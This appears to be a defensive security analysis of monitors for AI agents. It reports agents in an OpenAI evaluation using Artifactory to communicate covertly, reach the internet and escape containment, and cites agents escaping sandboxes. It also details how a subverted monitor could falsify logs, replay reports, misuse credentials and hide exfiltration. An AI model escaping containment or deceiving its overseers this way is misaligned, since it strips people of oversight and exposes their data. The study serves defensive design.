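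In the analysis of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, three principles had failed:

- Complete mediation failed because OpenAI's restrictions blocked direct connections but not all requests that Artifactory could send for the agents.
- Secure information flow failed because the service had storage that separate test runs could write to and read, which gave them a way to communicate.
- Least privilege failed because access intended only for fetching packages let the agents make arbitrary internet requests.

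The paper also considers the objection that sufficiently capable agents will get through any system meant to contain them. It argues that these failures call for better implementations and do not prove containment ineffective, but concedes that such implementations are hard to build around large, general-purpose services. The objection has some force, because the agents quickly got past the repairs. But Artifactory was a large product designed to distribute software, whereas Anderson required a small, fully examined mechanism. Artifactory's failure is therefore weak evidence about a purpose-built monitor. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this environment and, at least initially, denied its workloads all outbound network access.

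The reduced safeguards also mattered. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce by more than a hundredfold a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure. Such an attack would then be less likely, but the path through Artifactory would still have existed.

### Poisoned dependencies and updates

A monitor depends on software that other people write and distribute, and an attacker can alter that software without going through the agent. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes applications' requests to AI models, and some agent frameworks install it automatically. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, though the maintainers asked anyone who installed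 or upgraded the package during a period of more than five hours to check their systems.

The malicious code searched the machine for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, and sent them to a server the maintainers did not own. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the code ran as soon as a program loaded any part of the package. The maintainers told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised. A monitor running on the same machine would have had its credentials exposed too, even if it had checked every agent request correctly.

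The attack seems to have entered through Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses. Attackers had compromised Trivy, which LiteLLM used in its build process. OSV attributes the malicious releases to a token exposed by Trivy. LiteLLM says it believes the compromise began with Trivy, but its investigation is still open. If this account is right, the gateway's security depended on a scanner that its users may never have heard of and that would be easy to leave out of a list of the trusted computing base.

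LiteLLM users who installed the latest version of the gateway from PyPI during the attack could receive a malicious one. The official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and its dependencies, was unaffected because it specified exact versions. Specifying exact versions protects against a bad new release, but it delays security fixes until somebody updates those versions.

### Operator error

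People choose a monitor's settings and respond to its alerts, so they can defeat a monitor that works as designed. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers mistakenly let one network-testing command run without approval. The attack that stole secret keys from a developer's machine depended on this mistake. The attack on Cursor worked only if the user had made the mistake of turning off human approval for the connection to a ticket-tracking system or letting the editor run actions automatically.

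People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated correctly linked it to agents using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages when they handled the July outage.

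Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response. The June alert supports Axios' harsher account, because it reached people who understood much of what was happening and could have recommended stopping the run, and a better detector would not have corrected their decision.

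### The CrowdStrike outage

The most disruptive failure in this group came from an update to Falcon, a CrowdStrike security product. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel so that it can observe activity across the machine and block malicious programs. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed computers around the world. No attacker or AI agent was involved, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that ran critical services.

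The update contained new rules for detecting attacks, which Falcon treats as data rather than program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the software since February. A definition file specified 21 inputs for rules of a certain type, but the code supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never had to read it. A new rule required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read the missing 21st input, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed. Because this code ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

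Several precautions could have prevented or limited the outage. CrowdStrike's tests used rules that accepted any value for the last of the 21 inputs, so they never triggered the fault. The program that validated new rules assumed all 21 inputs would be present, and Falcon had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike also did not release the update in stages, which could have confined the crashes to a small group of machines. Microsoft's certification process tested each release of Falcon with the rules available at the time, but the rules that caused the crashes arrived months later.

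A monitor for AI agents could fail in the same way if it received frequent policy updates. Its developers might examine every line of its code and still miss a fault that appears only when a new rule triggers a part that had not been used before. Policy updates therefore need to be tested as thoroughly as the program that reads them.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch, added the missing checks and introduced staged releases. Customers can choose when and where to install new rules. The company says it moves security functions out of the kernel as Windows adds support for this, but that a robust product still needs a kernel driver for some of them. A serious bug in that driver could crash the whole machine.

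## What can a subverted monitor do?

An adversary who controls a monitor can make it report false state to the agent, the user or an auditor. The adversary can also use the monitor to carry out unauthorised actions, then hide them with false reports.

Most published defences for agents assume that neither will happen. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which tries to stop a hijacked agent from going beyond the user's request, assumes that everything the agent retrieves arrives without tampering. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a component that checks whether the user authorised the important values in a tool call, but excludes attacks on that component, its policy engine and its log. These limits are reasonable for work on prompt injection, but they mean that direct tests of a subverted monitor are scarce, and much of the evidence comes from older research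 on operating systems.

### Four kinds of false state

In the running example, a coding agent deletes an old build folder and uploads a report to a company site, and it learns the outcome of both from the monitor. A subverted monitor could deceive it in four ways:

- Omission leaves out something true.
- Alteration changes part of a true report.
- Replay presents a genuine report from another time or task as a current one.
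- Invented success reports an action that never took place.

The same methods work on the user who approves actions and on an auditor who later reads the log, if they also rely on what the monitor shows them.

| Kind | Agent | Approving user | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The site's reply warns that the upload replaced an older report, and the monitor drops the warning | The approval request names the report but not a second file that the monitor will send with it | The log has no entry for a deletion in the home directory |
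| Alteration | A directory listing swaps the names of the old and new build folders | The approval request shows the company's address in place of the real destination | The log gives the build directory as the location of a deletion in the home directory |
| Replay | The agent asks what is in the build directory and gets yesterday's listing | The monitor displays last week's report for approval and sends today's | Last week's receipt from the site appears as proof of today's upload |
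| Invented success | The monitor replies that the upload is complete but has sent nothing | The developer cancels the upload, and the monitor confirms the cancellation but sends the file anyway | The log records a finished upload, with a plausible time and file size |

Omitting a log entry takes a subverted monitor the least work and leaves an auditor nothing to examine. An altered entry may conflict with another record, but a missing one is noticed only if somebody expected to find it.

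A subverted monitor can easily report that an action succeeded when it didn't, because the reply is usually the agent's only evidence. Li and colleagues note that errors reach an agent as text, and a report of success is text too. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) says that agents trust the tools they invoke and that this trust is rarely checked. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make a broader argument in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), published on Schneier on Security, which treats an agent as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They argue that the observing step lacks authentication and integrity, and that a fast loop is no help "when the adversary controls your sensors and actuators". They were writing mainly about hostile web content and tools, but their description fits a subverted monitor even better because the monitor handles every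 observation and every protected action.

A subverted monitor can mislead an agent without forging anything, by replaying a report that was once true. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often replay leads agents into mistakes. In one example, a task checks the status of order 1837 and another has to cancel order 2941. The second task receives the first task's unaltered result, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

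The main experiment covered eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of work, including email and banking, usually with ten trials of each combination. After each trial, a separate checker reloaded the stored data to see what had changed. The average error rate was 65%, and in 64 of the 168 combinations every valid trial ended in the wrong state. Most of the variation came from the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 went wrong in about 2% of trials and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 97%, while the averages for the three frameworks were all between 60% and 69%. Across the full benchmark, which adds outdated, repeated and out-of-order results, the average error rate was 99%.

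The low rate for Claude Opus 5 suggests that a careful model can notice when a result concerns the wrong order. It is weaker evidence about a subverted monitor, which could pick an old result about the right order or edit the order number. Zhi and colleagues also found that the errors disappeared when the software around the agent checked that each result belonged to the current task. This check is a good defense against bugs and attackers who can only misdirect results. But if the monitor performs the check, an attacker who controls the monitor can disable the check.

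### Iago attacks

In the 2000s, researchers built systems that ran a trusted program on an operating system they did not trust. These systems stopped the kernel from reading or changing the program's memory, but the program still had to make system calls to use files, the network and the clock. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that a hostile kernel could carefully choose the values it returned from those calls to make the program undermine its own security and, in many cases, run any computation the attacker wanted.

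One of their attacks targeted a widely used web server, which had to make each encrypted connection unique so that nobody could record one and replay it. To do this, the server relied partly on the time and its process ID, both of which it got from the kernel. A malicious kernel that returned the same values twice could replay a recorded connection, and the server would accept it as new. If the connection carried a payment order, the payment could be made several times. The encryption had no flaw, but it depended on values that the attacker supplied.

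Checkoway and Shacham worked with a general model of such protection and did not claim to have broken any particular system. They also thought that programs with a narrow, carefully designed connection to the kernel might escape attack. An AI agent, by contrast, asks its monitor about almost anything and accepts free text in reply, which probably gives a hostile monitor more opportunity to attack than the kernel had.

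The agent might check the answers for consistency, for example by comparing a directory listing with the amount of free disk space. Other researchers had suggested that checking a kernel's answers would be simpler than computing them. Checkoway and Shacham did not refute this, but their attacks suggested that the difference was smaller than people had thought, because checking how a kernel manages memory may require understanding it completely. They left open whether a program can always check an answer when it arrives or must sometimes wait and compare it with later ones. Consistency checks should still catch a careless attacker.

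### SubVirt

*SubVirt* (King, Chen and colleagues, 2006) starts from the principle that whoever controls a lower layer controls what the layers above it see. An application gets its view of memory and files from the operating system, which gets its own view of the hardware from anything running beneath it. The team took the attacker's side and hid a virtual-machine monitor, which is software that runs a whole operating system inside a simulated computer, beneath Windows XP and Linux. Each system ran almost as before, but every keystroke and disk access now went through the monitor.

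The team then built several malicious services on top of it. One recorded keystrokes to find passwords, and another searched the disk for the password file and private keys. A third protected the hidden layer from discovery. When a known detection program tested for a virtual machine, the layer intercepted the test and returned the result that real hardware would give. The team also simulated a shutdown of the Linux machine. The disks stopped and the screen went dark, but the hidden layer kept control and resumed when the user pressed the power button.

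The attacker in this scenario needed administrator rights to install the layer and then had to keep it secret. Keromytis (2008) argued in a post to a cryptography mailing list that this was much harder in practice than people thought. King and colleagues themselves listed several traces that could reveal the layer, including slower programs, missing memory and unfamiliar devices.

This objection is weaker for a subverted agent monitor. Everyone knows the monitor is there, so the attacker only has to hide what the monitor does. The agent also sees mostly text and would have little reason to notice a delay of a few milliseconds. The attacker's main difficulty is keeping the false reports consistent with one another, which gets harder as they accumulate.

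### Why the agent's own tests cannot settle the matter

These precedents suggest a more general argument about what an agent can find out. Suppose the developer wants state A, in which the old build folder is gone, the report is on the company site and nothing else has happened. State B is the same except that the monitor has sent the developer's source code to an attacker. The agent needs a test that distinguishes B from A.

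Any such test is a series of questions followed by a verdict. Each question $q_i$ can depend on what the agent knew at the start, $k$, on its random choices, $r$, and on the answers so far:

$$q_i = f(k, r, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

An honest monitor in state A gives the answers $a_i = h(A, q_1, \dots, q_i)$. The subverted monitor is in state B, but it computes and returns the answers the honest one would give in A. The agent's first question is the same in both cases because the agent has received no answers yet. The first answer is then the same, which makes the second question the same, and so on for every later question and answer. The verdict depends only on $k$, $r$ and the answers, so it is also the same.

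If the agent makes random choices, the probability of each verdict is the same in both states. A test that raises a false alarm 1% of the time in state A will also raise an alarm 1% of the time in state B, and a test that never raises a false alarm will never detect the theft. A longer test or a more capable model makes no difference, because the argument holds for any number of questions of any quality. The same reasoning applies to a user who sees only the monitor's screens, or an auditor who sees only its log.

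The argument assumes that every reading, clock and log reaches the agent through the monitor, so it fails if the agent has even one independent channel. King and colleagues pointed out that a hidden layer takes up some of the computer's time, so a detector could look for it by timing a program. The layer could hide the delay by slowing down the system clock, but the user could still measure it with a wristwatch, whose reading is not one of the answers $a_i$. Jiang, Wang and Xu applied the same idea to security software in *Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based “Out-of-the-Box” Semantic View Reconstruction*. Malware can subvert a detector that runs on the same computer, so they reconstructed the computer's state from outside.

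An independent channel can distinguish between two states only if its readings differ between them. With the wristwatch, the developer may be able to tell that something is slowing the machine down, but not where the source code went. If the developer opens the company site on a phone with its own connection, they can check whether the report arrived, but not whether the build folder is gone.

Whether a channel is independent also depends on where the monitor runs. A terminal window on the developer's machine gives an independent view if the monitor is a tool gateway with no control over that machine. If the monitor is part of the kernel, the terminal reads the disk through the same subverted software. A subverted kernel could also give a false time to an agent that reads the system clock.

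The argument also requires that the monitor can produce the honest answers in time. This is easy in state B, because copying source code leaves the originals in place. If the monitor had destroyed the only copy of a file, it could not show the agent the contents. A careful attacker would keep a copy, but would then have to save any edits the agent made and return them later. The argument therefore shows what a capable attacker could achieve, but not that every subverted monitor would be this convincing.

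### False reports from an honest monitor

A monitor can also report false state when nobody has subverted it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give a condition that helps to separate the two cases. Let $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ be the set of effects that the monitor verified when the agent asked for action $a$, such as "delete this folder". Let $\mathrm{Eff}(S,a)$ be the effects that the action really has when it runs in state $S$. The check protects the system only if

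$$\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a),$$

which means that the action does nothing beyond what the monitor verified. The monitor also requires the verified effects to lie within the agent's current permissions $P$, and $P$ within a ceiling $B$ that the user fixed at the start. Together these give

$$\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a) \subseteq P \subseteq B,$$

so no action can exceed the user's ceiling, provided that every protected action goes through the monitor and the monitor itself is sound.

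Zhang and Zhang then construct a case in which an honest monitor applies its rules correctly, but the condition still fails because the monitor's record is out of date. A user allows a coding agent to edit files and run tests, but not to use the network. The agent's software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. When the agent asks to run the tests, the monitor checks its record, finds only a local test and approves. The test program then sends its output to an outside server. Because the monitor never updates its record, the agent can repeat this any number of times. The case is a formal construction, and the paper does not measure how often such cases arise in real products.

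Similarly, suppose the monitor checks a link in the build folder and finds that it leads to the old build. Before the deletion runs, another program changes the link to point to a folder of photographs. $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ contains the old build, but $\mathrm{Eff}(S,a)$ contains the photographs. The monitor logs the deletion of the old build, and this entry is wrong even though it matches what the monitor verified.

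Desktop agents are especially prone to this because they work from screenshots. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between a screenshot and the click that follows it. Over ten tasks, the average was 6.51 seconds and the longest was 13.23 seconds, mostly because the model needs time to interpret the image. Another program can change the screen during that gap. In 45 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, every click landed on a window that had appeared after the screenshot, while the agent mistakenly reported, based on the old screenshot, that it had clicked "Place Order".

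The window's position was tuned to where that model tends to click. It caught 58% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's. A second attack changed the web page without any visible difference, and it succeeded at least 91% of the time with each of the three models. As a defence, Xu took a new screenshot and list of windows just before each click and compared them with the earlier ones. With Claude, this detected the change in all 180 trials that altered the visible screen and raised no false alarms in 30 normal trials. It detected almost none of the invisible page changes, evidently because it didn't check the part of the page that had changed.

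An honest monitor reports what its records show, so its reports may be wrong if the records are out of date, and updating the records corrects the error. A monitor controlled by an attacker can report something other than what its records show, so updating them does not correct a deliberately false report. The condition on effects helps, but it does not detect false reports by itself. A subverted monitor could delete the old build folder exactly as approved and then tell the agent that the deletion had failed. Every effect would lie within $\mathrm{Req}(a)$, but the report would be false. An attacker can also make the monitor "verify" whatever effects the attack requires, which is why Zhang and Zhang list the monitor's integrity as a separate assumption.

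An investigator can rarely tell from one false entry which kind of failure occurred. Zhi and colleagues cite a vulnerability in a software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Because data was shared inside the kit, a correct response could go to the wrong client. If a subverted monitor were made to do the same thing, an investigator might well mistake it for a bug.

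### Unauthorised actions

An adversary already directs a subverted monitor, so they don't have to trick it into misusing its authority, as they would a confused deputy. The monitor can act without permission in four main ways.

**Using stored credentials.** The monitor in the running example holds the credential for the company site. An attacker who controls the monitor could use that credential to upload a different file, or to download other people's reports if the credential allows it. The site would receive a valid credential from the usual machine. The rule that limited the agent to certain uploads would give no protection, because the monitor enforced it. The only remaining limits would be those the site imposes on the credential.

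A subverted monitor can change an action's arguments after the action has been approved. For example, the developer approves the upload of a quarterly report, and the monitor sends a customer list instead. If the monitor sends the approved version itself, a compromised agent can't change it, but a subverted monitor still can. The monitor could also use one approval several times. Zhang and Zhang limit the number of actions each grant of permission allows, but in their design the monitor keeps the count, so a subverted monitor could ignore the limit.

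A monitor often runs as a background service, so it can act when no agent is working. A safety system that watches the model's output for suspicious behaviour would find nothing, because there would be no output. SubVirt's simulated shutdown is the extreme case, in which the user believes the whole computer is off. Acting during idle hours also carries a risk for the attacker, because an upload at three in the morning, when the developer's laptop was closed, would look odd in the company site's own records.

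**Attributing the act to the agent.** The monitor writes the log, so it can name the agent as the source of a request the agent never made. The entry would be believable, because agents do make mistakes and do obey injected instructions. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that an agent can put a wrong value into a tool call even when all its material is trustworthy and nobody has attacked it. An investigator who finds a wrong destination in the log might therefore blame the model, replace it and leave the subverted monitor in place.

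The monitor can also get the agent to make the harmful request itself. If the monitor swaps the names of the old and new build folders in a directory listing, an agent trying to delete the old build will ask to delete the new one. The policy allows deletions in that directory, so the monitor can approve the request and log it truthfully. If the model provider has a copy of the conversation, it would also show that the agent asked for the deletion. To detect the attack, an investigator would have to discover that the earlier listing was false. In the experiments by Zhi and colleagues, misleading results also led to wrong actions, which the agent always generated itself.

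### Using false state to hide an action

False state and unauthorised actions are most dangerous together. Suppose the agent asks to upload the report and the developer approves. The monitor sends the report to the company site, then uses another stored credential to copy a private code repository to the attacker. The agent receives the site's genuine reply, the developer sees the usual confirmation, and the log contains a correct entry for the upload. The attacker's only falsification is leaving the second transfer out of the log. Everything the monitor reported is true, so a spot check of the report or the log entry would find no problem.

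Deletion is harder to hide than theft. To hide that it has deleted the developer's source folder, the monitor has to keep a copy and answer every later request as though the folder were still there. The developer will discover the deletion as soon as they look at the disk without going through the monitor. An attacker who wants to stay undetected therefore has a reason to copy data and leave the originals alone.

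A subverted monitor can also obstruct its own repair by reporting false state. A suspicious developer might ask it to revoke the upload credential, install an update or shut down. The monitor can do nothing and report success each time, much as the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could wrongly report a task as stopped. Its reports are therefore poor evidence of repair unless someone confirms the result outside the monitor, for example by trying the revoked credential from another machine.

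Concealment increases the loss because it gives the attacker more time. As an illustration, if outside checks have a 10% chance of exposing the theft on any given day, it will last ten days on average. If false reports reduce that chance to 1%, the average rises to a hundred days. The attacker also gets any credentials the developer adds during that time.

The theft becomes harder to hide as more outside parties keep their own records. The stolen repository has to cross a network, and equipment beyond the monitor's control may record the size and destination of the transfer. The code-hosting service may log the download. One small theft through a service that keeps few records would be much easier to hide than a large one that continues for weeks.

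### What it still cannot do

A subverted monitor cannot forge signatures made with keys it doesn't hold. Suppose the company site signs each receipt with a private key that never leaves the site, and the receipt identifies the file and the time. The monitor cannot forge a receipt for an upload that never took place, but it can withhold a genuine receipt, or replay an old one if receipts don't identify the particular upload. Signatures don't protect against forgery if the monitor holds the signing key.

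Encryption has a similar limit. Checkoway and Shacham compare a program on a hostile kernel to one that communicates over a hostile network. Cryptography handles the network problem well if the program has secret keys and good random numbers. An agent with its own encrypted connection to the company site would benefit from this. In the arrangement described here, the monitor holds the credential and makes the connection, so encryption protects the report as it travels from the monitor to the site, but not from the monitor itself.

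A subverted monitor also cannot exceed the permissions that an outside service enforces. If the company site allows a given credential only to upload reports, the attacker cannot use that credential to download or delete them. The monitor cannot erase the site's own record of an upload unless one of its credentials permits that, and it cannot restore a file if it kept no copy.

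## Does placing the monitor outside the agent's reach remove the risk?

Many of the failures in coding agents happened because the monitor and the agent shared files, processes or a user account. Designers can prevent these failures by moving the monitor into the kernel, a separate virtual machine or another computer. Each move should make the monitor harder to tamper with, which was Anderson's first requirement. But moving the monitor doesn't guarantee that every action goes through it, which was the second, and the extra software may make the monitor too large to examine, which would violate the third.

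### Placements from nearest to farthest

The table assumes a hostile agent that can already run code of its own choosing.

| Placement | What the agent must break to reach the monitor | What the user still has to trust | What the monitor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | Nothing more | The agent program, its libraries and the operating system | The user's request, the conversation and each tool call |
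| Separate process | The kernel's barrier between processes, unless the two share files or an account | The kernel and every program with administrator rights | The tool calls that reach it |
| Kernel | The kernel itself | The whole kernel and anything that can load code into it | System calls, such as opening a file or a connection |
| Separate virtual machine | The software that separates the machines, or the monitor's code for handling requests | The host, its administrators and the monitor's own operating system | Requests that pass between the machines |
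| Separate confidential virtual machine | The processor's protection and its firmware, or the monitor's code for handling requests | The processor, its firmware and the monitor's own operating system | Requests that pass between the machines |
| Another host or a network processor | The monitor's network interface or its management system | The other device, its software and its operators | Tool calls at a gateway, or network traffic at a network processor |

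The semantic gap is narrowest inside the agent's process, though it doesn't widen steadily with distance. Errico notes that a monitor there can read the user's original request, the conversation and the agent's stored memory. But the agent's program supplies all of this, so the monitor can rely on that information only while the program is sound. A tool added later can also skip the check if its code doesn't call the monitor.

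The gap is widest in the kernel. A monitor there can detect that a program opened a connection and wrote data to it, but not that the agent was emailing a customer list, and it can't read encrypted traffic. Errico rates the kernel as the hardest of his four placements to bypass, but under his specification a product can't claim conformance with kernel monitoring alone. He recommends it as a second line of defence behind a monitor that interprets tool calls. A gateway on another host may therefore identify an action more accurately than a kernel monitor on the agent's machine, because the gateway receives the tool's name and arguments.

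If the monitor runs in its own virtual machine, the agent has to escape its own machine or attack the monitor's through the connection between them. However, *Creating Trust by Abolishing Hierarchies* (Castes, Ghosn and colleagues, 2023) argues that virtual machines force software to trust every privileged layer beneath it. For the monitor, those layers include its own operating system, the host's operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines). Whoever controls the host can read the monitor's memory or change its decisions, even if the agent never escapes its own machine.

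A confidential virtual machine deals with that problem by having the processor protect the monitor's memory from the host. This can greatly reduce the amount of trusted software, but Castes and colleagues point out that it requires a root of trust, a separate component in hardware or software that enforces the protection. The user then has to trust the makers of the processor and its firmware instead of the host.

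### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents under supervision, shows how these choices look in a product. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe its main parts:

- The gateway is the only part that users deal with. They use it to create agents, supply policies and credentials, and exchange messages with a running agent.
- The supervisor makes the decisions while the agent runs. It checks outgoing connections against the policy, adds credentials, opens the approved connections and passes the data back.
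- The sandbox holds the agent and its tools. A barrier around it blocks every network route except the one to the supervisor.
- The broker is a small program inside the sandbox that starts the agent. It intercepts the agent's attempts to open connections and forwards them to the supervisor, and it restricts which files the agent can open.

In the running example, the broker would let the agent delete the old build folder if the file rules allowed it. The broker would pass the upload to the supervisor, which would check the company site's address, add the credential and send the report.

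In documentation from May 2026, NVIDIA placed the supervisor inside every sandbox, where it could directly observe the agent's processes, file accesses, network traffic and credentials. In the later arrangement, the supervisor can run in its own container, a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the system. This makes the supervisor harder for the agent to reach, but the supervisor then depends on the broker for information about what happens in the sandbox.

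NVIDIA claims that even a compromised agent cannot override OpenShell's limits, because OpenShell enforces its policy outside the agent's process. This claim is reasonable for an agent that has only its ordinary permissions, but too strong for one that can exploit a kernel flaw. Open Source For You, a technology magazine, explains that OpenShell adds no kernel isolation mechanism of its own and relies on those already in Linux. If the agent and the supervisor run in separate containers on one machine, they share a kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel would also control the supervisor.

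NVIDIA is more careful in *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, which concedes that enforcement outside the agent is "not infallible" and that a policy can be wrong. It also treats any route around the enforcement layers as a defect in the architecture, and argues that a control is ineffective if the agent can decline to use it. By that standard, a monitor's location matters less than whether the agent can act without going through it.

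### How Airlock separates the agent from its monitor

Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft designed Airlock for the case where an agent escapes its sandbox and takes over the operating system underneath. They cite cases in which agents used misconfigurations and software bugs to escape containers and virtual machines. Airlock therefore gives each agent its own pair of confidential virtual machines, one for OpenShell's sandbox and the other for its supervisor and gateway. They also assume that the host may be hostile and cooperate with the agent.

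The agent's machine can reach the outside world only through two input/output devices, one for network connections and one for file operations. The monitor's machine serves both, and the agent's machine has no network card or disk that it could use independently.

Arm's firmware sets up this arrangement when the machines start. Each machine submits a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its initial software. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the hashes match its own measurements. It then creates a region of memory that only these two machines can access, removes any memory the agent's machine shares with the host, and prevents that machine from sharing more. Neither the agent nor the host can change the policy afterwards.

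The machines also need a way to notify each other that a request is waiting. Normally the host would deliver these notifications, so a hostile host could forge them. In Airlock, the firmware delivers them directly, and delivers only those that both machines' policies allow.

To delete the old build folder, the agent's machine puts file requests into the shared memory. A program on the monitor's machine passes each request to a policy engine and, if the engine approves, carries out the deletion on that machine's disk. The program doesn't follow links that lead outside the directory it shares, so the agent can't use a link to reach the monitor's files.

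The upload depends on credential substitution. The agent has only a fake credential for the company site. When the agent tries to connect, the supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, opens the connection from the monitor's machine, and replaces the fake credential with the real one. An agent that searched all the memory and files on its own machine would find only the fake credential.

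Substitution protects the credential from theft but not from misuse. If the policy allows uploads to the company site, a hijacked agent can ask to upload a customer list instead of the report, and the supervisor will add the real credential to that request. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised services from their guarantees. They also warn that a site may accidentally leak a credential to the agent by repeating it in a reply.

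### What remains exposed after the agent takes over its machine

An agent that gains full control of its machine through a flaw in the Linux kernel can remove the broker, ignore the file restrictions inside the sandbox and write any request it likes into the shared memory. The network policy should still hold, because only the supervisor can open an outside connection and it treats every request as untrusted. This design is safer than two containers with a shared kernel, where the same flaw could also expose the supervisor.

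The file policy looks less secure in this case. Airlock chooses which rules to apply based on the user account that made the request, but the agent's own kernel supplies the account number. Abdollahi and colleagues describe these numbers as claims that the policy engine has to interpret. The developer's restrictions apply to the sandbox's account, while a more basic set of rules governs the machine's administrator processes. A hostile kernel could presumably label the agent's requests as coming from the administrator. The monitor's machine would still apply a policy to the agent, but perhaps the basic rules instead of the developer's restrictions.

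Some channels to the host also remain. When the agent's machine reads certain device settings, the host has to handle the access, so an agent that cooperated with a hostile host could encode data in the values or their timing. The two could also signal through their use of shared hardware. These channels would let an agent leak the developer's source code to the host, but only if someone had already taken over the host or was running it dishonestly.

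A hostile host could also restore an older copy of the disk, which the hardware's memory protection does not prevent by itself. The monitor would then report old files as current, even though nobody had subverted it. Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype that detects this with a protected file system. On their test board, the protection slowed large reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second. They attribute the slowdown to the board's lack of hardware support for encryption and expect it to be much smaller on production processors.

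### Is Airlock's trusted computing base small?

Abdollahi and colleagues aimed to provide isolation with a small trusted computing base. They trust the hardware, the platform's firmware with their additions, and everything on the monitor's machine. The software on that machine includes a Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines, the programs that serve the two devices, and the service that writes the log.

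The components that Castes and colleagues added or extended total only about 12,600 lines, of which about 8,800 run as programs on the monitor's machine and 629 are in the firmware. But a trusted computing base also includes existing software, and they note that operating systems often contain millions of lines. Anderson considered GCOS III too large at no more than 300,000 instructions, so the monitor's machine is far too large by his standard.

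The claim is more convincing as a comparison with an ordinary virtual machine, where the user has to trust the host's operating system and hypervisor as well as the monitor's machine. With Airlock, the user no longer has to trust the host's software, although it can still delay or stop the work. The remaining Linux kernel has fewer jobs than a host's kernel would, and the agent doesn't run on it. The trusted base is therefore smaller, but still not small in Anderson's sense.

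The monitor's kernel is also directly exposed to the agent's data. Abdollahi and colleagues could handle the agent's network data in either an ordinary program or the kernel of the monitor's machine, and they use the kernel by default because it was faster on their board. That kernel therefore reads data structures that a hostile agent can write, and a serious flaw in this code could give the agent control of the monitor's whole machine. Using the slower program would add another barrier.

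Abdollahi and colleagues state that if an attacker takes over the monitor's machine, Airlock no longer enforces its policy or protects the credentials, and nobody can trust the log entries the machine writes from then on. Entries already copied to an external log should survive, which helps an investigator but doesn't stop the attacker.

They argue that Airlock is secure by going through the possible routes of attack and explaining why each is closed. Their experiments measure speed. They report no attempt to break into the monitor's machine, so the paper gives no estimate of $q$, the chance that an attacker subverts the monitor. Such an attempt would at least have tested the code that handles the agent's requests.

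### What the separation costs

Airlock needs processors with Arm's confidential computing features, and no such processor was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues wrote the paper. They used a software emulator to check that the design worked, and measured its speed on a low-cost development board that emulates the Arm security hardware. They describe the speed results as a best-effort approximation.

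The evaluation used 12 tasks from a benchmark for personal agents. Four mainly used the disk, four mainly memory and computation, and four mainly the network. Each task ran six times with all of OpenShell in one confidential virtual machine and six times with Airlock. The agent program, OpenClaw, connected to the GPT-6.1 Sol model over the internet.

| Measure | OpenShell in one machine | Airlock | Change |
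|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Local system time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Local system time, network tasks | 16.5 s | 25.9 s | +57% |
| Time waiting for the model, per task | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |

Local system time, which covers shell commands, file access and the agent program's own processing, rose by a third. A user would notice a much smaller slowdown because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The local slowdown would be more noticeable if the agent used a faster model or called it less often. The external log adds a further delay that these figures leave out.

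The differences between tasks show how rough the 7% figure is. Disk tasks were 4% faster with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps, an average of 7.7 instead of 8.7. Abdollahi and colleagues found that local system time per step increased by 28%. Part of that increase may come from how they divided the board's resources. The single machine had three processor cores, while Airlock gave the agent's machine two and the monitor's machine one.

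Tests of the individual devices explain some of the slowdown. Throughput over the network device was 51–70% lower than between two programs on the same machine. Very short messages were slightly faster, but a 256-kilobyte exchange took more than twice as long. Most file operations were within 14% of normal speed, but throughput fell by 35% for a program that saved every small write to disk before continuing. The slowdown therefore depends on what the agent does. Uploading one report would hardly be affected, while moving large datasets could take much longer.

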